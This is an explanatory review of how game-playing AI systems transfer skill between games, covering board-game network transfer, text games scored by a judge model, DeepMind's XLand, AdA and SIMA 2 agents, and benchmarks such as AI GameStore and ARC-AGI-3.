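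For many pairs of games, transfer made no difference. In Squava, a game on a 5×5 board where four in a row wins and three in a row loses, every transferred network scored between 45% and 51%. Perhaps 20 hours of training is enough for a fresh network to learn such a small game well, which would leave little for transfer to improve.

The largest gains tended to be in large games, where the opponents were far from fully trained. Large boards are slower to simulate and their games last longer, so a fresh network gets through less training in 20 hours. These networks had 160 chip-hours of training, compared with 60,000 for AlphaZero's shogi run. The network trained on shogi was so weak that a network trained only on Hasami Shogi, which has one type of piece and no way to return captured pieces to the board, won 53% of their shogi games. Minishogi's 97% win rate was therefore also against a weak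 opponent.

The Minishogi result is still interesting because it holds when total training time is equal. Both networks had trained for 20 hours, and the one trained on Minishogi, a smaller and quicker game, was better at shogi. The Gomoku network, by contrast, won only 37% of Connect6 games when each side had trained for 20 hours in total. Its 95% win rate came after 40 hours of training, against an opponent with 20. Testing whether the time on Gomoku was worthwhile would require training the fresh Connect6 network for 40 hours too.

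Network size also explains some of the gains. The network transferred from Hasami Shogi had about 190,000 weights, while the fresh shogi network had 3.2 million, so the smaller one could probably play and train faster. When the two networks were the same size, the transferred network's win rate fell from 89% to 67%.

Chance may explain some of the rest. Hex and Diagonal Hex networks have the same number of weights, so equalizing their sizes should have changed nothing. The two sets of results are in effect repeat runs, yet they often disagree. For example, a network that moved from 7×7 Diagonal Hex to 11×11 Hex won 15% of games in one set and 56% in the other. The result for a single pair is therefore weak evidence, and patterns that hold across many pairs are more reliable.

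*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a larger set of tests, which transferred networks in both directions between 150 pairs of variants from nine board games. The results again included many successes, with and without fine-tuning, and some cases of negative transfer.

### Why transfer turns negative

Diagonal Hex is the clearest example of harm. In Hex, a player wins by joining two opposite sides of the board with a chain of neighbouring stones. In Diagonal Hex, only stones a diagonal step apart count as joined. The board, stones and moves are the same in both games, so the transferred network can process every position, but it has learned to build chains that don't count in Hex. Networks from 13×13 and 19×19 Diagonal Hex lost every game of 13×13 Hex, even after 20 hours of practice, in both sets of results.

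Soemers and colleagues suggest that the value output may be part of the problem. Ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, so a network moved between them starts with badly wrong predictions of how games end.

The old policy could also do harm because it affects which games the network learns from. In self-play, a network that strongly prefers bad moves will mostly play them and may rarely try good ones. An untrained network has no such preferences and explores more widely. McEwan and Thielscher therefore predicted that resetting the layer that chooses moves would help when two games are less alike. Soemers and colleagues tried something similar on variants of the same game. They reset the final layers of both the policy and value outputs and saw few major changes overall, so the harm probably isn't confined to those layers.

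Transfer is more likely to succeed between games with similar goals, but goal similarity alone doesn't determine the result. In misère Hex, a player who completes a chain loses instead of winning. A network trained on ordinary 11×11 Hex at first lost every game of misère Hex, but after 20 hours of practice it won 98% of games against a network trained only on misère Hex. The original weights may have become useful after further training because recognizing chains helps a player both complete and avoid them. However, a network trained on 19×19 Hex won only 3% of games after the same practice, so this explanation is incomplete.

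A network's score without further training is therefore a poor guide to how useful its weights are as a starting point. Negative transfer may also be temporary. Each of these networks had 20 hours of further training, and a longer run might have removed the handicap or shown that it was permanent. The experience with OpenAI Five suggests that a permanent handicap is possible.

### Carrying over only what is general

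One way to avoid harmful habits is to transfer less. The program in Banerjee and Stone's *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer* (2007) carried over only knowledge about the structure of the upcoming choices, and none about boards or pieces.

For each of its possible moves, the program looked at every reply by the opponent and every answer to that reply. It labelled each resulting position as a win, a loss, a draw or unfinished, then merged branches that looked the same. This produced a small diagram, which the researchers call a feature. One feature is a fork, where the program can win on its next turn whatever the opponent does. A fork in tic-tac-toe and a fork in Connect-3 give the same diagram, although the boards look different.

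The program learned tic-tac-toe first and found 12 features. It gave each feature F a value, averaged over the positions σ that matched it:

value(F) = Σ w(σ)Q(σ) / Σ w(σ)

Q(σ) is the learned value of a position, from 0 for a loss to 100 for a win, and w(σ) is the number of times the program visited it. In a new game, any position that matched a feature started with that feature's value, and all others started at 50. The program then updated these values through ordinary learning.

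Banerjee and Stone tested whether a program could use what it had learned in tic-tac-toe to learn Connect-3, a small capturing version of Go, and Othello on a 4×4 board. They report that it learned better policies faster than a program that started from scratch. Against some opponents, it also learned faster than a program that searched equally far ahead but assumed perfect replies, because its values reflected how those opponents had played in tic-tac-toe. For example, one feature had a value of 43 against a short-sighted novice and 60 against a player who deliberately made bad choices near the end.

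This is real transfer between games with different rules, but it covers very little of each game. The features reach only a couple of moves ahead, so they help mostly near the end. Their values were crude. A fork guarantees a win, so it should be worth 100, but the tic-tac-toe values for forks were between 54 and 64. The features also can't represent a move that immediately loses the game for the player who makes it, because that never happens in tic-tac-toe. The researchers left the training needed to learn tic-tac-toe out of their comparison, arguing that one source game can serve many others. That is reasonable for tic-tac-toe, which takes little training, but would be harder to defend for chess.

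### Learning from many games at once

Another approach is to train the first network on several games, so that what it learns from any one game has less influence. McEwan and Thielscher describe Actor-Mimic, an influential method for video games. It trains a separate expert on each game, then trains a single network to match each expert's move probabilities. When its developers used a network trained on 13 games as the starting point for seven new games, learning improved in six.

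McEwan and Thielscher adapted the method to variants of Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim. They found that transfer could significantly reduce training time, and that learning from several experts worked best of the methods they tried. Learning from several experts requires much more training before the new game begins, because researchers have to train every expert and then the shared network.

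"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" (2022), the Atari study mentioned at the start, extended the idea by training on 41 games before fine-tuning on new ones. Training on so many games first would reduce the total amount of training only if developers reused the network widely. Atari also makes transfer easier than board games do, because every game uses the same screen and controller. A good result on Atari shows that a network can reuse what it has learned about images and controls, but provides little evidence about transfer to games with new kinds of moves.

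The direction of transfer also matters in video games. McEwan and Thielscher cite experiments in which training on a simple game called PuckWorld greatly reduced the time needed to learn Snake, but training on Snake gave no such benefit in PuckWorld.

### Cross-entropy games for language models

Language models avoid the problem of mismatched boards and moves, since they read and write text in every game. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, use this to propose a whole family of text games in which transfer is easy to measure. A second language model acts as judge, and the score depends on how surprising it finds a piece of text:

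xent(s) = −log P(s)

P(s) is the probability that the judge gives to text s, so unlikely texts have high values. The value of a hint t is the amount by which it reduces the surprise:

xed(s|t) = xent(s) − xent(s|t)

If a story has a surprise of 200 on its own and 185 after the hint, the hint scores 15 points. The experiment used three games, and each requires a hint of ten *tokens* (words or parts of words) that shares no words with the stories.

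| Game | Aim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single Text | Make one story more predictable | xed(s|t) |
| Multi Texts | Make three stories more predictable with one hint | xed(s₁|t) + xed(s₂|t) + xed(s₃|t) |
| Dex Texts | Make one story more predictable and another less | 2 × xed(s₁|t) − xed(s₂|t) |

Hongler and Emil made three copies of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and trained each on one game by reinforcement learning with 20,000 stories. GPT2-XL, an older model, was the judge. They then tested every copy on all three games with 600 stories. To compare the results, they define

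transfer value of A for B = (gain on B after training on A) / (gain on A after training on A)

If training on A raises the score by 10 in A and by 4 in B, the transfer value is 0.4. A negative value means training on A improved play in A but harmed it in B.

Skill clearly transferred between the games, but learning Single Text helped more with Dex Texts than learning Dex Texts helped with Single Text. Part of this asymmetry may come from the scoring, because Dex Texts counts the first story twice. A model that got better at writing hints for one story could gain up to twice as many points in Dex Texts without having learned anything extra. Dividing each gain by what a model achieves after the same training on the game being tested would remove this effect.

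The three games also share a format, a judge and a ban on repeated words, so a model could improve at all of them by learning to obey the ban or by learning which phrases GPT2-XL responds to. The experiment shows that training on one text game can help with a very similar one. A test with a different judge for each game would show whether the models had learned to summarize or had learned what works with one judge.

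In the 2026 successor, Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, propose using transfer to decide what a model should practise next. A program would generate candidate games and add the one with the highest value of

O = (qd + bp) / l

Here q is how much the new game improves play in the earlier ones, d is how much can be learned from it that can't be learned from them, and b is how much it improves results on outside tests. The weight given to those tests is p, and l is the length of the game's code, which lowers the score. Because q and d are multiplied, a game has to be both useful and new to score well on the first term. A near-copy of an earlier game would have a high q but a d close to zero.

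The proposal depends on the hypothesis that sequences of these text games can teach approximately anything that any other sequence of tasks can teach. Three similar games are far too few to support that. The board game results are also a reason for caution, because training on Hex or Diagonal Hex could ruin play in the other even though the two games look almost identical. A practical version would have to measure transfer between many pairs of games, in both directions and over repeated runs, and the time spent on those measurements would offset some or all of the training time saved.

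## Agents in 3D games they were not trained on

Most of the board game experiments transferred a network from one game to another. Another approach is to train a single network on so many games that it can handle a new one immediately. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) presented this as a response to a limitation of AlphaZero, which had to be trained separately on each game.

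Researchers have mostly tested agents on unfamiliar games using 3D video games, where the player sees a simulated world from the inside. Walking, picking things up and using menus work in much the same way in most of these games, so, as with Atari, an agent may score well in a new one largely because the controls are familiar.

### XLand, a generator of games

XLand is a DeepMind program that generates small 3D worlds and games to play in them. Each world has floors, ramps and movable objects in four shapes and three colours. Each game gives every player a goal, made of simple statements about what is near, on, held or seen. Hide and seek needs only two:

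- seeker's goal: the seeker sees the hider
- hider's goal: the seeker does not see the hider

Longer goals join such statements with "and" and "or". A player earns a point for every step at which its goal is true, up to 900 points in a two-minute game. The network receives its goal as an input, so it doesn't have to infer the goal.

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents on about 700,000 of these games. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so a filter compared the agent with a player that acted at random. It accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored high on it but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The accepted tasks changed as the agents improved.

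The researchers tested the final agent on 1,678 combinations of world and game kept out of training, and on 42 tasks they designed by hand. The hand-designed tasks included a version of Capture the Flag in which each player has to get two cubes onto its own base. The agent played Capture the Flag without having trained on it, and it earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve.

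That last result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent earns some reward even if its goal is true for only one step out of 900. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any specific task. For example, it would try things until it recognized that it had met its goal.

The agent's weights were also a useful starting point for further training. After 100 million steps of training on a new task, the agent improved greatly, while a network trained from scratch often failed completely. Those steps took about 30 minutes of computing in DeepMind's setup, but would take about five months at XLand's normal speed.

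All XLand games share the same controls, movement, physics and building blocks, so a held-out game is a new goal in a new layout. This is a bigger change than a new Procgen level but a smaller one than moving from chess to shogi.

### AdA and learning within a few attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, a DeepMind agent that may have to discover some of its world's rules for itself. Agents in the first version of XLand did not have to do this. XLand 2.0 added rules such as "if a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears". A task can show these rules to the player or hide some or all of their contents.

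AdA gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so any improvement comes from what it remembers. AdA learned to use its memory because training also gave it up to six attempts per task, and remembering what had happened led to more reward in later attempts.

In one held-out task, AdA spent its first attempts trying different pairs of objects and sometimes reached a dead end. Once it found the right pair, it fetched the objects more and more efficiently, and by the eighth attempt it performed almost as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator.

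The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks, and both improved at a similar rate over the attempts. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. AdA failed a few tasks that people solved, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which the researchers say is extremely rare in XLand. So AdA adapted well to new combinations of familiar elements but had trouble when a task required something that was very rare in its training.

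"Human timescale" refers only to the test. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is over 400 years of play if each step is one observation. The variety of tasks also mattered, since networks trained on a pool of 25 billion distinct tasks did better on new tasks than networks trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was larger for the bigger network.

### SIMA 2 and how it learned to play

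XLand could generate an enormous number of tasks, but they all took place in one simulated world. DeepMind's SIMA project used commercial video games, which look different from one another and each have their own menus, tools and mechanics. SIMA 1, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, so it didn't understand words that weren't in them, and it couldn't reply.

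*SIMA 2* (2025) replaced most of this with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Google's foundation model. The agent receives a video of the screen and an instruction, but no hidden information from the game, such as object coordinates. It writes text that software converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements, and it can also write replies to the user or reasoning for its own use. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

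The researchers trained SIMA 2 in three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. Training had two main stages.

1. **Imitation.** People played the games while the software recorded the screen and their actions. Some described afterwards what they had been doing. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so that each instruction really did cause the actions after it. Gemini Pro, a larger model, added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. The researchers also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities.
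2. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent then practised tasks that a program could check, each with a starting situation, an instruction and a test for success. The researchers dropped tasks that people couldn't finish within a time limit.

In these ten environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources. Short time limits lowered the human scores, because some tasks allowed only three seconds and people often ran out of time. Each test started from a saved position that wasn't in the training data, but the games themselves were familiar, so these results show performance on new tasks in known games.

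### The tests in ASKA and Minecraft

The researchers kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of training entirely. ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, was first released in June 2024, so Gemini had probably read less about it than about older games. Minecraft, by contrast, has a great many guides online. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo collection, with 15 different starting conditions for each.

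SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two of the 50 kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, such as collecting coal and fighting zombies. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an adjacent object, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use menus it had never seen.

SIMA 2's score of 26 out of 50 counts kinds of task, so it is not a 52% success rate across attempts. If one success was enough for a kind of task to count, the success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% (26 successes in 750 attempts) to 52%.

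For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, gave them written instructions on the controls and main mechanics, and measured their first attempts. These players succeeded in about 32% of attempts on 25 ASKA tasks and about 19% on 16 Minecraft tasks. The researchers concluded that SIMA 2's initial performance was approaching that of a first-time human player. They also warned against relying heavily on a direct comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

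I think that warning matters a lot, because the newcomers' low scores partly reflect time limits and unfamiliar controls. The researchers also said that a person could learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, and after that no longer counted as a beginner.

"Roughly a beginner's level" is therefore a reasonable summary of SIMA 2's performance. Most of these tasks were short and came with an instruction, such as gathering berries or opening a particular menu, so the agent didn't have to decide what was worth doing, and nobody was trying to stop it. By contrast, AlphaZero had to choose its own plans against opponents that were already stronger than any human. SIMA 2 is much more general than AlphaZero but much weaker relative to people, so the two results together are not evidence for an agent that is superhuman in games it has never played.

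To test whether an agent is superhuman at ASKA, we would need to compare it with experienced players on a measurable result from a whole game, such as the time needed to establish a village. SIMA 2's developers acknowledge that it still struggles with long tasks and has a short memory. Gemini agents have since finished Minecraft by writing code, but they used ready-made commands instead of a keyboard and mouse.

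The researchers also tried SIMA 2 in two less familiar settings, without measuring success rates. With a person giving it instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-based game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool. It worked out from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it should hold down the mouse button. It could also navigate realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces explorable worlds from text or images.

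### What Gemini supplied, and what game training cost

SIMA 2's success in a new game could come from Gemini's general knowledge or from SIMA 2's training on other games. To separate these effects, we would need to test the same Gemini model without game training in the new game and subtract its success rate from SIMA 2's. This would be a version of the jumpstart measure used for board games.

The researchers tested unadapted Gemini models only on SIMA 2's ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts, so the 2025 models needed training to act in these games. Because SIMA 2 had practised in those environments, the comparison doesn't measure how much of its training carried over to ASKA or Minecraft.

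General models have improved a lot since then. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 4 Argon completed 82.7% of the tasks in OpenHA, another set of Minecraft tasks, with no additional game training. Their much smaller agent, which had trained partly in Minecraft, completed 69.6%. OpenHA and SIMA 2's tests aren't directly comparable, but the researchers' 2025 statement that competent play doesn't emerge from general pretraining now looks too strong, at least for a game as well documented as Minecraft.

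Game training may still be useful for speed. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment on four game benchmarks that compared GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model, with a small model trained on gameplay.

| | Game pauses while the model thinks | Game keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Small model trained on games | 33.9 | 29.5 |

The general model made better decisions when it had time, but many came too late when the game kept running. We should therefore check whether a test pauses the game before comparing a general model with a specialized agent, or either one with people.

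Training on games also made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks, a case of negative transfer. The table shows how its scores changed from the original Gemini model's.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes, so a model that had scored 60% in mathematics would score about 51% after both stages. *SIMA 2* describes the losses as minor, and they are small compared with those of some earlier models, which lost the ability to hold a conversation after training only on actions. But a loss of about a sixth of the mathematics score and a fifth of the science score is substantial, especially since the researchers had mixed in general data to prevent it.

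### Practising in a new game without human players

The researchers built a way for SIMA 2 to improve at ASKA by playing it, using two more Gemini models. One sets a task that the agent can probably complete, based on the current situation. The agent attempts it, and the other model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

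The first experiment used a fixed list of ASKA tasks instead of the model that sets tasks. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

In ASKA, the agent had practised the same tasks on which the researchers measured it, so the test didn't measure general skill in the game. The same Gemini model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the agent may have learned partly to earn high scores from that model. The researchers had adjusted the model's scoring to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

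A second experiment is better evidence because it measured progress in the game itself. The full system set its own tasks and concentrated on the agent's weaknesses, such as ASKA's unusual crafting menu. After this training, with a person instructing it step by step, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It had learned to do this without any human demonstrations of ASKA, though an experienced player would probably not find it difficult.

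In a third experiment, the agent practised in generated city scenes and also improved at most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it hadn't practised. Those tasks mainly involved finding things, so the agent probably got better at navigating.

After this practice, ASKA is no longer a held-out game for SIMA 2. This practice is a form of fine-tuning in which the agent's general skills make its first successes possible, and those successes become training data. It also requires a game that the agent can play repeatedly without serious consequences.

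### NitroGen and Game-TARS

NitroGen and Game-TARS are two other agents trained on large collections of games. Liu and colleagues report a held-out result for each, along with results for their own agent, Script2Play.

| | NitroGen | Game-TARS (MoE-mini version) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40,000 hours of human play | About 22,000 hours, from human play and reinforcement learning |
| Held-out test | Five 3D games from OmniGameArena | Four maps in ViZDoom, based on the shooting game Doom |
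| Score | 0.064 | 14.54 |
| A general model's score | 0.473 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 11.32 (GPT-5) |
| Script2Play's score | 0.640 | 12.92 |

Game-TARS and NitroGen were evaluated on different tests with different scales, so we can't tell which is better, but we can compare each with the other systems on its own test. Game-TARS did somewhat better than GPT-5, which suggests that its training helped in an unfamiliar shooting game. NitroGen did far worse than a general model. On the three games for which Liu and colleagues also give a score for random play, NitroGen averaged 0.060 and random play averaged 0.032.

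NitroGen's low score may be due more to the test than to a lack of skill. Luo and colleagues explain that NitroGen learns to connect recent images with actions and doesn't take instructions in language, while the games Liu and colleagues chose require the player to follow instructions. It also plays with a gamepad. A fairer test would use games whose objective is obvious from the screen.

Script2Play scored much higher in OmniGameArena than agents trained on far more data. It learned from only 150 hours of play, all of it by programs. A coding agent wrote small games for particular skills, mostly in Roblox. For each game, it also wrote a scripted player that could read the exact position of everything in the world. Script2Play learned to imitate these players from the screen alone.

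The developers also checked whether agents followed instructions by creating pairs of tasks with the same scene but different instructions, such as to shoot all the red targets or all the blue ones. A scripted player that aimed for the blue targets had to fail when the instruction was to shoot the red ones. Without such pairs, an agent can appear to follow instructions when it is only doing the most obvious thing in the scene. The check is simple, and other researchers could adopt it.

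### What training on more games adds

Luo and colleagues summarize a study that compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of games and model size. More data improved play in the training games. More variety also helped in related games, but only a little in very different ones. Early in training, the models learned to use the interface, which helped them in games of all kinds. Later improvements were limited to the training games and similar ones. This suggests that the ability to use the controls transfers more widely than an understanding of how to win.

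Even when games share an interface, the "up" key may move the character in one and tilt the camera in another. In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by training an agent on actions defined by their effects. They collected more than 1,000 games and trained a network to give similar codes to actions that produce similar motion under similar physics, and different codes when the physics differs.

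To choose an action, IPR-1 first uses a model that understands images and text to propose several sequences of these codes. A second model predicts what would follow from each sequence and estimates its value. The agent then takes the best one, and another component translates it into the game's controls. Like MuZero, IPR-1 uses a learned model, but it shares that model across many games.

Zhang and colleagues report that IPR-1 improved as they added training games, that the improvement carried over to games it hadn't seen, and that it beat GPT-5 overall. They scored agents on how long they survived, how many new situations they reached and how well they achieved goals. Survival and exploration are sensible measures of basic competence, but an agent can do well on both without being good at winning.

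In the most informative experiment on what transfers, Liu and colleagues divided some of their Roblox games into three types: combat, traversal (running and jumping over obstacles) and dodging. They trained seven copies of the same small model, one on each possible combination of types, and tested them on three unseen games made with a different game engine. Each test game mainly required one of the three skills.

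| Training | Monster Shoot (combat) | Obstacle Run (traversal) | Last Stand (dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Traversal | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Combat and traversal | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.118 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| Traversal and dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| Random play | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

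Skills clearly transferred to new games with new graphics, but only to games that required the same skills. Every model that hadn't trained on combat scored zero in the combat game. In the other two games, models that hadn't trained on the matching skill scored close to random play.

Some combinations of training also lowered scores. Adding traversal to dodging reduced the score in Last Stand from 0.744 to 0.427, because the model kept running forward and fell sooner. Having less dodging practice doesn't alone explain the drop, since adding combat reduced the share of dodging practice by the same amount and the score didn't fall. Training on all three types gave a lower average score than training on combat and dodging alone. Each model played only ten rounds of each game, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

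Liu and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model only on Minecraft, using 27 hours of scripted play. It completed 45.9% of the OpenHA tasks, but it averaged 0.028 in the five OmniGameArena games, about the same as random play.

These results affect how we should read Script2Play's own high score, because its developers chose its skills by surveying popular games and public benchmark tasks. The test games were new to the agent, but the developers had a good idea of what kinds of skill such games would require. A stricter test would choose the games afterwards, as the general game playing competitions did, and include some that depend on skills the developers hadn't thought of.

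## General AI models in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 and Script2Play trained on video games before they played new ones. General models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, by contrast, are trained for writing, programming, research and many other tasks, and a tester can try them directly on a new game. The tester gives a model and a group of people the same amount of play each in a game that none of them has played before, then compares the results.

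### Making the comparison fair

The tester has to control the harness, the number of actions, the time, the cost and what the model already knows about the game.

Prior knowledge is the hardest factor to control, so some testers invent games and keep them off the internet. But a model that has read about a game may still play it badly. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had leading models play Zork, a 1977 text adventure whose walkthroughs may well be in their training data. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points, and adding advice from the game's manual made no difference. ChatGPT repeatedly went back to open a mailbox it had already emptied. The experiment included no human players, so it doesn't show how far the models were below a human beginner.

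A harness that discards what the model has learned makes the model look worse than it is. If people build their own understanding of a game into the harness, the score partly reflects that understanding rather than the model's ability. As an extreme demonstration, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on a set of public games by replaying human moves.

Counting actions penalizes blind trial and error but ignores how long the player thinks between actions. According to *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406.5 hours, or about 17 days, over two attempts to finish Pokémon. Action counts also ignore how much computing the player uses. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates competition systems that run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours from frontier models with no such limit, and scores from the two groups aren't comparable.

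A tester can rarely equalize all five budgets at once. A model that thinks for ten minutes before each move may match a person's action count and still be useless in a real-time game. The practical solution is to fix one budget, usually actions or playing time, and report the rest.

### The early 2026 case that models fail

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in an early 2026 paper that AI is still bad at learning new games. They predicted "almost certain failure" for a language model playing a game it hasn't seen, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

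NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* outlines the limits of three kinds of AI system. Reinforcement learning needs huge amounts of practice and tends to produce skill that fails when the game changes. Search needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models learn mainly from text, not from sequences of game situations and actions, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software that people wrote for that one game.

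Togelius and his colleagues proposed a test in which a system would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store. It could not train on any of them beforehand, and it would have to win in about the playing time a person needs, which might be tens of hours per game for a skilled person. They called this "a very hard challenge that we are nowhere near solving".

Because the test's designers don't pick the games, developers can't easily narrow it to what their systems do well. But games that reach the top 100 attract guides and videos, which soon end up in training data, so testers would need to use games released after the model's training ended. They would also have to define winning for open-ended games such as *Red Dead Redemption*, Popular Science's example, where finishing the missions isn't obviously the only goal.

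Togelius had direct evidence for his pessimism as a co-author of the GVGAI-LLM tests described earlier, in which language models did badly at simple arcade-style games. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he says that language models "fail" at an older game benchmark he updated to test them.

### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but smaller experiment in *AI GAMESTORE*. They collected thousands of games from the App Store and Steam and kept popular, highly rated ones that a player could learn in a few minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. This produced 100 games and took about half an hour for each. The researchers published only a tenth of them, to keep the rest out of training data.

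In the study, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also got two minutes of game time. The harness paused the game every second so that the model could choose its next actions, and gave the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes.

The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median. This doesn't mean it scored 8.5% in a typical game, because the researchers used a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. Suppose a model scores 25% of the human median in 65 games and 1% in the other 35. Its ordinary average is 16.6%, but its geometric mean is

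25^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 8.1%

The general AI models made almost no progress in roughly 30–40% of the unfamiliar games. In most of the others, they scored about 10–30% of the human median, though they beat it in a few easy games. They also took about 12 to 18 times as long as people, including pauses.

The models did about equally badly in puzzles and turn-based games, where timing matters little, so slow reactions probably don't explain the gap. They were weakest in games that depended on memory, planning, or working out how the game behaves.

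I think this is good evidence that the 2025 models were poor at picking up casual games. It is weaker evidence about learning, because two minutes allows only a first impression, and Togelius and his colleagues had tens of hours in mind. The games also closely resemble their commercial originals, so some may have been more familiar to the models than intended.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

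ARC-AGI-3 doesn't even give the player a description of the game. The ARC Prize Foundation based it on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, and explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning, which the model has to find out by acting.

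The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable real-world pictures, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To keep the games different, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the two games were probably too similar.

There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55. The official scores for commercial models come from the *semi-private* set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers to test their models. These games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

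Scores depend on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with n levels gives later levels more weight:

game score = (1 × level 1 + 2 × level 2 + … + n × level n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A model's overall score is its average across games. Caps limit the extra credit it can earn for beating the human baseline.

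| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 | 3 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.58 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 17.2%. It finished three of the five levels, which would have earned it 40% at the human pace.

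Models that perform very differently can get the same moderate score. A model that finishes every level with 1.8 times the human number of actions scores about 31%, and a model that is very efficient in some games but fails at the rest might score the same. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then, finishing the level would earn only 4% of the credit, so stopping early saves a lot of money and barely lowers the model's score.

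ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which the designers required before considering a game for the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but we would expect an average well below 100% because many testers didn't finish and the baseline comes only from people who completed the level.

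### Six months of scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The table gives official scores on the semi-private games.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the Opus 5 figure from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra's 62.7% appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, along with a second score of 99.9%. ARC Prize got the two scores by testing the same model with two harnesses, and most of the difference comes from how much each harness let the model remember.

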